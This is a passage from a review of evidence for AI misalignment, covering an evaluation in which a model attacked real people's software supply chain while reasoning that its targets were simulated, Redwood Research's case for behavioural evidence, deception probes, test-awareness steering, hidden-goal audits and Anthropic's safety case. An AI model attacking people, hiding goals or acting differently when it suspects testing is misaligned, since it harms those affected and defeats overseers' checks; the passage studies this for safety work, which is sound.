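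A model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well, so its good behaviour proves less than usual, but the suspicion doesn't excuse bad behaviour. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software supply chain during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the evaluation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

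### Evidence that would persuade outsiders

Amodei hopes that a model's internals will also provide proof. In 2025 he thought there was no compelling evidence that AI systems were dangerous in this way, and that interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun". *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes nearly the opposite view. Redwood asks what would get a company to do something costly, such as withdrawing a model from use.

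A tool for reading a model's knowledge might report that a proposed action would have terrible consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident. Redwood Research doubts that the people in charge would act on this report, however good the tool's record, if nobody could see how the action would do harm even after an explanation. It also doubts that they would act on a deception probe that fires more strongly when the model gets a fake chance to escape. To persuade enough people, the evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that they can understand.

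This is a prediction about people, and better tools with a public track record might change it. For now, sceptics would have good reasons to doubt internal evidence. A director who hears that a deception probe has flagged a model could ask how often such probes flag honest models, and the benchmarks have not settled this.

Redwood Research sees two ways for a model's internals to contribute to persuasive evidence. First, they can lead researchers to hard-to-find behaviour, for example by pointing to an input on which the model does something plainly terrible. Second, they can support one interpretation of behaviour already observed. If a model sabotages safety research, readings from its activations might help show whether it was malicious or confused. Redwood Research would give such readings only minor or moderate weight unless they also predict what the model does.

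Much of the existing evidence fits this view. On CHIVE, readings from activations did not improve predictions of behaviour, so they would not meet Redwood Research's condition for giving them a larger role. The Sonnet 4.5 audit comes closer to meeting it, because the investigators steered the model along an internal direction and produced bad behaviour that anyone could read. But a critic could say that the steering caused the behaviour instead of revealing it. Redwood Research raises a related concern that, with enough effort, someone searching for bad inputs might make any model look misaligned.

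Evidence that doesn't persuade outsiders can still be useful inside a company. Staff who believe it can restrict what the model may do, or test whether a change in training makes the warning sign go away. A company could also commit in advance to a specific response if a detector fires, which would settle the argument about the evidence before anyone had a stake in the answer.

### What a safety case could claim today

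A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same form. The third of its eight claims about misalignment is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that Anthropic does not know about. Four separate arguments support this claim. They concern experience with earlier Claude models, experience with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. Only the alignment assessment rests on auditing the current models.

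Combining arguments in this way is sensible because none of them has to be conclusive, but they are not fully independent. Earlier models seemed free of hidden goals partly because earlier audits found none. If those audits and the new one would all miss a certain kind of goal, multiplying the effects of the good record and the new clean result would overstate the assurance. The report lists among its limitations that the model may be more aware of being tested than Anthropic believes, and that some forms of misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than expected.

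Other claims in the report don't depend on finding the goal. The sixth is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if a model has unknown general misalignment. Probes and other monitors can support this kind of claim more easily, because they only have to catch harmful actions, not explain them.

Outside review of such arguments is still limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's argument using only the internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Such a review can test whether the conclusions follow from the evidence in the report, but not whether Anthropic's tools would have found a hidden goal. METR expects the terms of future reviews to be different.

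Anthropic became less confident because of something its models had done. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, and attributes the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents.

The tools could support some specific claims now. A developer could report how often a probe catches a named kind of cheating at a fixed rate of false alarms, on the tasks where the developer tested it. It could also report how much a model's misbehaviour rises when researchers steer against test awareness, compared with random steering of the same strength. For hidden goals, the most useful evidence would come from planting a variety of them in copies of the model under review, mixing in copies with nothing planted, and giving them all to auditors who don't know which is which. In its safety case, the developer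 could then report a catch rate and a false-alarm rate for that model, though only for planted goals.

Claiming that the model has no hidden goal would take much more evidence than a clean audit. If the auditors caught 58% of the planted goals and flagged 10% of the copies without one, a clean result on the model itself would lower the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 4.9%, assuming that a real goal was as easy to find as the planted ones. To reach 0.1%, the rest of the safety case would have to lower the odds roughly another fiftyfold.
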